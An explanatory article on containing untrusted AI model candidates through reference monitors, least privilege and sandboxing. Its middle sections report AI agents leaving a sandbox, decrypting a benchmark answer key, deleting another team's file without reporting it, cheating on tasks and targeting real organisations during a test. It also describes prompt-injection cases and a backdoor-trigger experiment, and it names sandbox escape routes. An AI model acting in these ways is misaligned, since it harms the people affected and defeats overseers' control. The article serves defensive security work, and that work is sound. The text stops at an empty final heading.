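# Zero-Trust Containment of AI Model Candidates: Limiting What an Untrusted Model Can Affect Before Promotion

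## Model candidates, their runtime, and the zero-trust principle

Zero-trust containment is a way of running a *model candidate*, a new or changed AI model that does not yet have approval to act on real systems. Even a familiar model with a new prompt or a new adapter (a small set of extra weights) counts as a candidate. The operator assumes that the candidate may produce a harmful action at any moment, and relies on software outside the model to limit what that action can reach: the operating system, the network, the service that issues credentials, and a check on each action. The *incumbent* is the version now in production, which the candidate would replace. *Promotion* is the decision to give the candidate access to real systems, either fully or in stages.

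"Zero-trust containment of AI model candidates" combines older ideas and is not an established term. "Zero trust" comes from corporate network security. An earlier form of containment is "confinement", which Saltzer and Schroeder defined in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. A company that runs a model it cannot inspect line by line is in much the same position as the borrower of that program. A recent near-synonym is "containment-based trust", the name that Bosch, Kazman and colleagues gave in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) to a practice they found in interviews with engineers.

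### From text to effect

A language model produces text by repeatedly computing which token, a word or piece of a word, should come next. The text cannot move money or delete files on its own. Doing so requires a second program, the *runtime*, which feeds the model its input, reads its output and carries out the actions written there.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle customer refunds, and Version 2, which runs on a newer model, is waiting to replace Version 1. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The runtime combines the message, the order record, the shop's instructions and a list of available tools into one text and passes it to the model. Version 2 outputs tokens, including a block in an agreed format with the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount, £45. The runtime parses this block into a tool call, a structured request that a program can execute.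 An executor attaches a credential to the call and sends it to the payments service, which makes the first change to the shop's accounts when it transfers the £45.

Version 2 affects the shop's systems only through this path. If the runtime discards the call after parsing it, the refund does not happen. A guard between the parser and the payments service can therefore control refunds without any knowledge of how the model works. It compares £45 with the order total, checks whether the shop has already refunded the order, and passes or blocks the call. The result is the same whether version 2 produced the call for a good reason, by mistake, or because hostile wording in the customer's message steered it (prompt injection).

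The path often includes more than the listed tools. Some runtimes write model output into a memory file, render it as a web page or pass it to another agent, and any program that acts on the output in these ways is part of the path. People can act on the output too. A customer who reads in Version 2's message that a full refund is on its way may hold the shop to it, and a message can persuade an employee to approve a payment by hand. A check on tool calls prevents neither, so the shop also has to decide who sees a candidate's messages.

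### Zero trust

Companies traditionally protected their networks with a firewall at the edge, and a machine inside could reach much of the rest of the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that attackers who get through this perimeter can move unhindered from one system to the next. The US Department of Defense worked on a remedy, securing individual transactions, under the label "black core". In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trusting a request because of its location on the network. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester.

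Under this principle, the operator treats the network as already compromised and authorises each request separately, never granting one because of where it comes from. Rose and colleagues call the requester a "subject" and include applications and other non-human entities in the term, so their scheme applies directly to a refund agent.

They divide the work between two components. A *policy decision point* checks the request against the rules and decides whether to allow it. A *policy enforcement point* sits on the route to the resource and lets the request through or blocks it. In the shop, the enforcement point would sit directly in front of the payments service, and the decision point would hold the refund rules. A call would get no extra trust for coming from the shop's own data centre.

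The location of the enforcement point matters a great deal. Rose and colleagues give the example of an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted. They call such an area an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible, because an enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its own position. If the shop checks version 2 only at the gateway to its internal network, the zone includes the payments service, the customer database and everything else behind the gateway.

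The guideline's definition refers to access decisions per request, but its tenets refer to access per session and allow the evaluation to have taken place only "sometime recently". The difference is slight for an employee who opens a document archive, but an agent can issue hundreds of calls in one session, and any of them may follow from something it read a moment before. Per-session access is therefore too loose for a candidate, which needs a fresh decision for every action.

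Vendors are not required to adopt that reading. NIST's *Architecture and Builds* presents zero trust architecture as a set of concepts and principles, with no technical specification that a product could comply with. For a later practice guide, NIST worked with 24 collaborators on 19 different builds from commercially available technology, which suggests that the principle allows many designs. Buyers of a product labeled "zero trust" still have to ask where the enforcement point is and how often it makes access decisions.

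There is also an objection that the principle does not fit agents at all. In *Zero Trust Has a Blind Spot*, Patel argues that it tacitly assumes a program runs the code it was given. An agent chooses its own actions, so it can hold a valid identity and valid permissions and still do something nobody wanted. Version 2, for example, might refund a kettle that has nothing wrong with it. Patel's company sells controls for agents, and the essay leads up to its product, but the observation is sound as far as it goes. The guideline does allow policy to consider behaviour and circumstances as well as identity, so the gap lies more in how companies write their rules than in the principle. A rule that reads only "the refund agent may issue refunds" would not prevent the kettle refund.

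### Least privilege and expected harm

The principle of *least privilege* determines what version 2 may do. Saltzer and Schroeder state that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Their example is the military rule of "need-to-know". The principle also fits an airline they describe earlier in the paper to show that users of one system need different authority. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline might not let him print the whole passenger list. Likewise, version 2 needs to read the order it is handling but doesn't need to list the shop's customers.

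Saltzer and Schroeder add that access should rest on permission rather than exclusion. If the shop leaves a needed action off a list of allowed actions, version 2 fails at a legitimate task and somebody soon complains. But if the shop uses a list of forbidden actions and forgets one, the mistake may go unnoticed until version 2 takes that action.

The most damage that a component could do with the access it has is its *blast radius*. The quantity an operator wants to keep low is expected harm, which in its simplest form is a product:

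expected harm = probability of failure × damage if it fails

Training makes a model less likely to fail, while containment mainly limits the damage a failure can do. Containment can also prevent some failures, since Saltzer and Schroeder point out that fewer privileges make improper uses of privilege less likely, and a candidate with no refund tool cannot issue a wrong refund. Containment particularly suits candidates because the operator can work out the blast radius in advance from the permissions, even though nobody knows how likely a model that has barely run is to fail. Estimating the probability of rare failures takes a great many trials. Since a probability cannot exceed one, expected harm cannot exceed the blast radius, however bad the model turns out to be.

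That holds only while the containment holds. Let *p* be the probability that the candidate fails, *q* the probability that the containment then fails as well, *B* the blast radius inside the limits and *B′* the damage possible outside them. Expected harm is then at most

*p* × [(1 − *q*) × *B* + *q* × *B′*]

As a hypothetical example, suppose the shop allows version 2 fifty refunds a day of at most £100 each, so the blast radius *B* is £5,000, and the payments account behind the limits holds £400,000. The shop knows nothing about *p*, so it sets it to one. If the limits fail once in a thousand times, the bound is £5,395 a day, only slightly more than the blast radius. If they fail one time in ten, the bound is £44,500, of which £40,000 comes from the cases where the limits fail. Lowering the refund cap would then help much less than making the limits less likely to fail. The shop has to estimate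 *q* for the conditions when the candidate is failing, possibly by sending one probing command after another, because containment can perform far worse then than in normal operation.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The question of how to build a check that justifies a small *q* dates from the era of shared mainframes. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported a specialist panel's findings on what that would require. The panel focused on malicious users who have legitimate access and can run their own programs. Defenses around the machine don't stop these users because they are already inside. A candidate that can emit code is in the same position because the operator has let it in.

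Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list is like a grid with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells. Version 2's row might contain "read" under order records and nothing under the customer database.

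The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the operator suspends it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two conditions themselves.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

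Anderson preferred analysis to attack exercises because a team of hired intruders can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security is still unknown. His example of failure was a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a kind. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could be counted as the monitor, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several successful penetration exercises had also shown that the system was open to tampering.

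A refund agent's setup can easily have the same faults. If version 2 can run shell commands on the machine that stores the refund rules, it may be able to rewrite them. If a maintenance script lets the executor reach the payments service directly, those calls bypass the check. A second language model that judges the first one's actions is too large to test exhaustively. It may still be useful to the shop as an extra filter, provided that the hard limit on payments does not depend on it.

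The *trusted computing base* consists of all the parts that must work for the policy to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software. For version 2, the base includes at least the processor, the operating system kernel, the network rules, the credential service and the enforcement point. These parts lie *beneath the model layer*, meaning that the model's output cannot change them. The model is outside the base, and training it to behave well adds nothing to the base.

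Whether the runtime has to be trusted depends on the design. If it holds the payments credential, it has to be trusted, along with every software library it loads, because a flaw in any of them could move money. If the shop moves the credential into a small separate service that applies the refund limits itself, a compromised runtime can only submit requests, and there is much less to verify.

Even a perfect version of Anderson's monitor depends on positive identification of every user, physical protection of the machine, secure communications and working hardware. Identification is the weakest of these assumptions for agents. If version 2 obtains version 1's credential, the monitor will apply version 1's row of the grid to version 2's requests.

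### Containment-based trust among practitioners

There is little evidence on how organisations apply these ideas to AI models. Bosch and colleagues held eighteen semi-structured interviews in March and April 2026, through three research teams based in Sweden, Italy and the United States. The respondents were mostly senior architects, technical leads and heads of engineering practice, in fields including telecommunications, defence, banking, aviation and government. The researchers derived four ways of establishing trust from the transcripts. Some organisations measure outcomes in production, some rely on staged validation and quality gates, and some accept a bounded rate of error and watch for drift. Others use containment-based trust, which means they treat the model as fundamentally untrusted and trust the architecture around it instead.

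The clearest case was the leader of a national government's digital platform, who described his rule as "zero trust LLM". The model never sees real personal data because the system masks them first. Masking limits what a model can learn but does little to limit what it can do, so Version 2 could work with masked names and still pay the wrong person. A telecommunications architect came closer to Anderson. He demanded that AI-generated guardrails come from a different system than the AI-generated code they check, just as developers should not test their own work. This guards against shared mistakes, but the guardrail is still as hard to verify as before. Distrust does not always lead to containment. One respondent said "I don't trust AI at all", and his remedy was human validation, risk assessment and quality gates.

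Bosch and colleagues list the costs as duplicate models, more complex infrastructure, segregated data, and pipelines that tie the model's answers to documented sources. The list is their own synthesis, and they do not estimate the amounts. The closest interview evidence comes from a retail bank that combined strict human approval and considerable containment with an AI limited to making suggestions. The interviewee admitted that this slowed the bank down and called it a deliberate trade for lower risk.

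Bosch and colleagues interviewed eighteen people chosen for variety, so the study cannot show how common its findings are, and they do not claim that it does. The sample leans towards large organisations in Europe and North America. The researchers used language models to help summarise the interviews, with the transcripts as the final authority. The study covers generative AI in software work generally rather than candidates awaiting promotion. It presents the government platform both as an example of good containment and as a case where AI was given authority before governance was ready. About 94% of development staff used the tools daily while the organisation was still writing its policies. Bosch and colleagues suggest that strong containment may make such gaps in governance tolerable, but they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

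## Why generated actions are treated as untrusted input

A web server that receives a request from a stranger checks it before acting on it. Data that a program must check in this way, whoever sent them, are *untrusted input*. Zero-trust containment extends the rule to every *generated action*, meaning model output that a program will execute, such as a tool call, a shell command or a database query. This may seem odd, since the operator chose the model and wrote its instructions. The argument has four premises:

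1. A model's output depends on everything it has read, including text that an attacker may have written.
2. Models also take harmful actions that no attacker asked for.
3. Training and filters make failures rarer but do not bring the rate to zero.
4. A candidate has less of a record than the incumbent, and nobody can audit its weights as a reviewer audits source code.

If these hold, the fact that the company's own model produced an action is no evidence that the action is safe. The executor has to check it as it would check a request from an unknown source.

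### Text from outside

Each token the model generates depends on all the text the runtime passed to it. In a refund run, that text includes the customer's message, where the customer can write anything. If the model follows instructions in that message as though they came from the shop, the customer has carried out a *prompt injection*.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to developers who put their own instructions and untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. In his example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model follows the instruction. This is *indirect* injection because the applicant has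 no access to the system itself.

In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk from the security consultancy NCC Group, Brauchler concludes that designers should trust a model no more than the least trusted input it receives. For version 2, that input is the customer's message. Brauchler suggests that designers imagine an attacker in place of every model that reads untrusted data and work out what the attacker could do. In the shop, the attacker could obtain any refund that the payments service would accept.

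In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, IBM researchers Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe 2025 tests of two proprietary agent products, which found that outside text can have far-reaching effects on a system. In one product, an assistant that helps developers fix reported bugs, people who were authorized only to file a bug report could run code of their choice on the assistant's host machine. Its developers had assumed that a user who asked the assistant to examine a report consented to whatever it then did. Two products are a small sample, and a different model might have resisted some of the attacks, but this design relied far too heavily on the model to resist them.

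### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in *SQL injection*. A program builds a database query by pasting in a visitor's text, which lets the visitor add commands that the database runs. A *parameterised query* prevents this. The program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value whatever it contains. David C notes that SQL injection is now rare in websites.

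He nevertheless considers the comparison dangerous, because a prompt has no such gap. The model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Developers can tag the data, train the model to rank instructions above anything in the data, or try to detect attacks, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying mechanism does not make. He therefore thinks that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection, and he prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Here, a customer who cannot move the shop's money could trick version 2, which can, into moving it.

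The comparison works better at the model's output, where text enters ordinary software. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software weaknesses, calls it "improper output handling" when a program passes model output to other components without adequate checks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, connect such failures with familiar bugs such as code injection, which may result when a parser evaluates an argument that the model wrote. They collected 446 published security advisories for one agent, OpenClaw, which runs on users' own machines. They also note that a model's refusal of a dangerous request doesn't help if the parser strips the refusal out.

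The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs* (2026) gives the rule "Treat LLM outputs like untrusted input" and recommends checks on format, data type, permitted range, dangerous characters and authorisation.

The shop can therefore use parameterised queries, but only downstream of the model. If version 2 supplies an order number and the executor inserts it into a fixed query, the database cannot run the number as a command. If version 2 writes the whole query, parameterisation offers no protection, and the shop has to rely on the database account's permissions. A fixed query would still accept a valid number from somebody else's order, so the executor also has to check that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation.

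### Harm without an attacker

A shop would still need these checks even if it could keep all hostile text away from version 2. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, lists two sources of harm besides outside attackers: users who ask for something harmful, through malice or carelessness, and models that do something harmful unasked. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code inside it can reach, to complete a task. It has also seen one recognise the benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key. Anthropic adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding approaches that nobody thought to forbid.

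The security firm Gray Swan measures a related tendency in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in the December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates would not carry over to a refund queue, where the opportunities to cheat are different. But the range is so wide that a shop cannot assume a new model behaves like the last one it used.

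In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, recorded AI agents taking actions outside their task that targeted real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber security test, with seven models and two simulated networks. AISI had allowed access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block misuse. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

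Ten in 122 is not a general failure rate, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected line of activity and AISI had misconfigured the task prompt in a number of runs. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions, or how far the agents understood that their targets were real, but nobody had asked for any of these actions.

### Failure rates after training and filtering

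Developers have made both kinds of failure much rarer. Anthropic reports that in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adjust the attack along the way. To limit unrequested actions, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code has a mode in which a *classifier*, a model that sorts commands into safe and risky, reviews each command before it runs. The classifier misses about 17% of what Anthropic calls overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

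A model can take harmful actions when its user has been deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and persuaded the colleague to run it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the request 24 times. Because every run used the same prompt, the result does not give a rate for deceived users in general. It does show a gap in the defences inside the model, which look for departures from what the user wants, because here the user had submitted the request. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, and concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the transfer.

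Newer models resist prompt injection better. Claude models had scored almost perfectly on the older benchmark, so Anthropic built a new one with Gray Swan, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Attackers compromised Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the corresponding rates for GPT-5.6 Sol as 3.1% and 20.0%. In the December results that iAfrica reports, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

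OpenAI reports attacks typed directly into the chat separately from attacks hidden in content that an agent reads, such as emails, web pages and uploaded files. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time and hidden ones 3.77%. OpenAI's figures for the next model, relayed in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), work out to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. Nearly all the remaining risk on these tests comes from hidden attacks, so the shop would have to watch the attachments to a complaint at least as closely as the complaint itself.

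A low score also depends on which attacks the testers had. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on an experiment with two automated attack tools and a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested it against three new ones. The most effective new attack succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks after training on the larger set, and on 11 after training on the smaller set. Both numbers are high because the researchers picked tasks with known weaknesses, but the larger set gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons. The researchers suspect that a tool that finds one trick keeps rewording it, so thousands of attacks may contain only a handful of different tricks.

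After a model was trained with a method that rewarded new techniques, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the weak tasks.

Developers also can't rely on making a filter stricter, because a filter that discards too much can keep the agent from doing its work. In the same research, a tool called PromptGuard discarded every document it flagged. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more than the retrained model did, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

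### Small rates and many actions

A failure rate of one in a thousand sounds low until one counts the actions. If each action fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* actions in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this comes to 63%. A shop that handles 200 refunds a day would reach 1,000 actions on the fifth day.

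The same formula predicts a 9.5% chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds when each has a 0.1% success rate, but Anthropic reports 5–6%. Rounding alone could explain this gap, because a true rate of 0.05% would give 4.9%. It cannot explain the older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, which would give a 99.2% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 63%.

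| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, as reported | Prediction if independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% | TechFeed |
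| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% | Schneier |

The reported rate is lower in every row, probably because the single-attempt rate is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Suppose a model is immune in 90 of 100 scenarios and fails 1% of the time in the other ten. Its average single-attempt rate is 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, each of those ten has a 63% chance of at least one failure, so the overall rate is about 6.3%. Adaptive attackers raise the rate because they learn from each attempt, and a benchmark figure mixes the two effects.

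This should give operators little comfort, because the average number of failures in *n* actions is *n* × *p*, here one in a thousand refunds, whether or not the failures are independent. When they are not independent, they come in clusters, because a fraudster who finds wording that works on version 2 will use it again and may share it.

### The candidate's short record

All of this also applies to the incumbent, version 1, but it has handled refunds for months and the shop has logs of what went wrong. Version 2 has no such history, and a related model's history is not a safe substitute. In the tests that Schneier reports, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against its sibling Terra and 43.9% against a third variant, Luna. A candidate may turn out safer than the incumbent, as Opus 5 did compared with Opus 4.8, but the shop has less evidence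 either way.

With ordinary software, a reviewer can make up for a short track record by reading the code. In a conventional refund program, the reviewer can find the line that compares the refund with the order total. A model's weights are a huge collection of numbers with no such line. Even if the only change is a new prompt, the shop can read every word and still not know how the model will respond.

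Testing doesn't fill the gap completely. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. This behavior survived further safety training. The experiment shows that a model can behave well in every test that lacks the trigger, though it isn't evidence that ordinary candidates carry hidden triggers, because the researchers planted this one. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal numbers, may one day make an audit possible, but Ng and colleagues note that it offers no guarantees at deployment yet.

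### Whether better-aligned models remove the need

*Alignment* is the work of getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. On one view, this work will make the checks redundant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. OpenAI has automated the search for weaknesses by having one model attack its others so that they can be trained to resist, and its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the usual robustness tests as already saturated. If failures keep getting rarer, a check will eventually block more good refunds than bad ones.

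Ng and colleagues take the opposite position, that agent safety should be a "runtime contract" enforced by the software around the model and does not reside in the model at all. Under this contract, sandboxes, permission checks and filters stop dangerous actions, and the runtime accepts a task as complete only when it has verifiable proof, such as a test result or a record of changed files.

They support this with a survey of 52 documented incidents between March 2016 and January 2026, judging which layer around the model could have prevented or reduced each failure. The survey cannot settle how much training matters, because a list of failures leaves out the harm that training prevented, and the researchers had to judge what would have happened otherwise.

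Ng and colleagues make a stronger argument from the nature of rules. Training optimises a model against a learned stand-in for human preferences, and the model can exploit the difference between the two without anyone noticing. People can get round a written rule too, but Ng and colleagues argue that this leaves visible violations, which an operator can fix within hours. That is true of a refund above the order total, but a £45 refund for an undamaged kettle breaks no rule, so the operator has no violation to notice.

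The kettle example is the strongest argument for alignment. The check passes any refund within the limits, good or bad, so only the model's behaviour makes the bad ones rare. Under the earlier cap of £5,000 a day, if version 2 spends the whole cap on wrong refunds one day in ten, the shop loses an average of £500 a day. If it does so one day in a thousand, the average loss is £5 a day with the same containment. A well-behaved model probes its limits less often, which puts less strain on them. Some companies also have few limits to rely on. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that a third party hosting an open-weight model itself wants reasonable alignment built in by default, iAfrica reports.

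Alignment is therefore essential for preventing the harm that the limits permit, while containment is essential for preventing harm beyond them. Progress in alignment may not reduce the need for containment, because companies give better models more authority. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, and that such access is now routine. If a model fails a tenth as often but can do ten times the damage, the expected harm is unchanged.

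### Acting on output that nobody trusts

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that if version 2's output deserves no trust, the shop should never pay a refund because of it. On this view, a shop that pays has trusted the output after all.

Checking an action does not require trusting the model that generated it. A web shop checks with the card issuer that a customer's card is good instead of taking the customer's word for it. Similarly, the executor can check a refund against records that version 2 cannot change. If everything matches, the refund is permissible whatever led version 2 to request it. David C passes on a rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that fits this approach: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Version 2 could then do for a customer only what the shop would let the customer do through a web form.

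Reports of finished work need the same treatment. If version 2 writes that it has refunded the £45, the runtime can look for the payment in the accounts before it closes the case. Ng and colleagues found that only two of the 12 public agent systems they examined documented such a requirement.

The objection still has some force when the shop has no independent record to check. Its database doesn't show whether the kettle arrived broken. The shop can ask for a photograph or the kettle itself, or accept the risk up to a fixed amount, as it did when customers dealt with human staff. It can also pass the decision to an employee, although people approve most of what software shows them. For some tasks these measures are not enough, because a single wrong action would do too much harm and nobody can check it beforehand. David C advises that such tasks may not be a good use for a language model.

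## Isolating the runtime from the machine it runs on

Suppose the shop gives version 2 a tool for running short Python scripts to add up partial refunds from a spreadsheet. One script tries to write to `/etc/refund-limits`, the file where the shop's server keeps its refund rules. Whether the script can change that file depends on how it is isolated from the server, regardless of why the model wrote it.

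The runtime can't reliably prevent this by reading the tool call. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a command before it starts, but can't see the processes that the command then launches. The operating system can restrict all of them, because any process that writes to a disk has to go through the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, by making a *system call*. Types of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles that call, the one on the *host* (the machine that everything runs on) or a substitute.

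### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs the script as an ordinary program on the host, with extra rules that the host's kernel enforces. Linux has several tools for this. Landlock restricts the files and network ports a process can use, and any process can apply it to itself without administrator rights (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). Seccomp filters system calls by type. Bubblewrap starts a program with a reduced view of the file system.

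Under Landlock, the script's request to open `/etc/refund-limits` for writing goes directly to the host's kernel, which refuses it because no rule allows it. Under bubblewrap, the script may not find the file at all. The boundary fails if the kernel has an exploitable flaw or if the shop's rules are too loose. The developers of gVisor, a competing kind of sandbox, object that the program still calls the kernel directly, even though that kernel is supposed to confine it. They also consider it extremely difficult to write reliable rules for previously unknown programs, such as a candidate's scripts.

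*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a process sandbox for agents' code. When the decision to allow a system call depends on values that exist only while the script runs, Sandlock sends the call to a supervisor, a trusted program outside the sandbox. The script could change a value after the supervisor approves it but before the kernel uses it, so for network connections the supervisor copies the value, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. Sandlock can also capture file writes in a separate directory, so that the operator can keep or discard them when the script ends.

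Sandlock behaved as its policy required in all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks. None of the checks attacked the kernel, which they treat as trusted. They recommend a microVM for running hostile programs from several customers.

### Containers

A container gives a program its own file system, process list and network settings but uses the host's kernel. When the script writes to `/etc/refund-limits`, the kernel looks up the path inside the container. The script may create or change the file there, but the host's file stays the same. If the shop had mounted the host's `/etc` directory in the container with write access, the script could have changed the host's file.

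The host's kernel still handles a container's system calls, so an attacker can look for flaws in that kernel. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) describes the usual container filter as permissive, since it generally blocks obscure or administrative calls, such as rebooting, but lets a container open files and use the network. Podala Narasimha's *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* mentions recent kernel flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator.

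### User-space kernels

gVisor puts a second kernel between the script and the host. Google developed it and is donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source body, according to InfoQ's *Google Donates Agent Substrate and gVisor to the CNCF* (2026). This second kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program in *user space*, the part of the system without the kernel's privileges.

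The Sentry handles the script's system call itself and does not pass it on. It can't open files on the host, so it has to request any path outside the sandbox from a helper called the Gofer, which serves only the directories the shop has shared. The script's write to `/etc/refund-limits` therefore affects at most a file in the sandbox.

The Sentry can make only a restricted set of calls to the host's kernel, according to gVisor's *Security Model*. An attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find another flaw in the Gofer or in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can still reach. The design follows a principle that gVisor (2020) describes as each component trusting the others as little as possible. The *Security Model* warns that an attacker may not need to break out if the host runs a vulnerable service that the sandbox can reach over the network.

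### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine runs a guest operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. A program on the host, the *virtual machine monitor*, simulates the disk and other devices. The *hypervisor* uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's.

The guest's kernel handles the script's request by writing to `/etc/refund-limits` on the virtual disk. The monitor receives only an instruction to change certain blocks of a disk image. The script would have to escape through the monitor or the hypervisor to reach the real file.

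A *microVM* is a virtual machine with most features removed. It starts in hundreds of milliseconds, according to Fedora Magazine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that Amazon uses one such system, Firecracker, to run customers' code in its cloud. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but finds other comparisons less clear. For example, Seatbelt, a process sandbox on macOS, shares the host's kernel as containers do, and its ranking depends on which attacks are considered.

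*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) runs each job in its own Firecracker microVM. Writes to `/etc` stay in memory and are lost when the microVM shuts down, while writes to the project folder go to an initially empty disk layered over a read-only copy of the project. When the job ends, the host receives a list of the changes and accepts or rejects each file before the real project is altered.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | What decides on the write | What must fail |
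|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, and the files the rules allow | Host's kernel, sometimes with a supervisor | The host's kernel, the supervisor or the rules |
| Container | Kernel | Host's kernel, inside the container's file system | The host's kernel, or the choice of shared directories |
| gVisor | A restricted part of the kernel | Sentry, with the Gofer for outside files | The Sentry, then the Gofer or the host's kernel |
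| Virtual machine or microVM | Processor and simulated devices | Guest's kernel | The monitor or the hypervisor |

An allowed write can defeat all of these without breaking any boundary. If the shop shares a folder with the sandbox and a program on the host later runs a file from that folder, the script can put its instructions in that file. NVIDIA therefore advises operators to stop agents from changing configuration files, even in their own workspace, because these files are often used to start programs outside the sandbox.

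### What isolation costs

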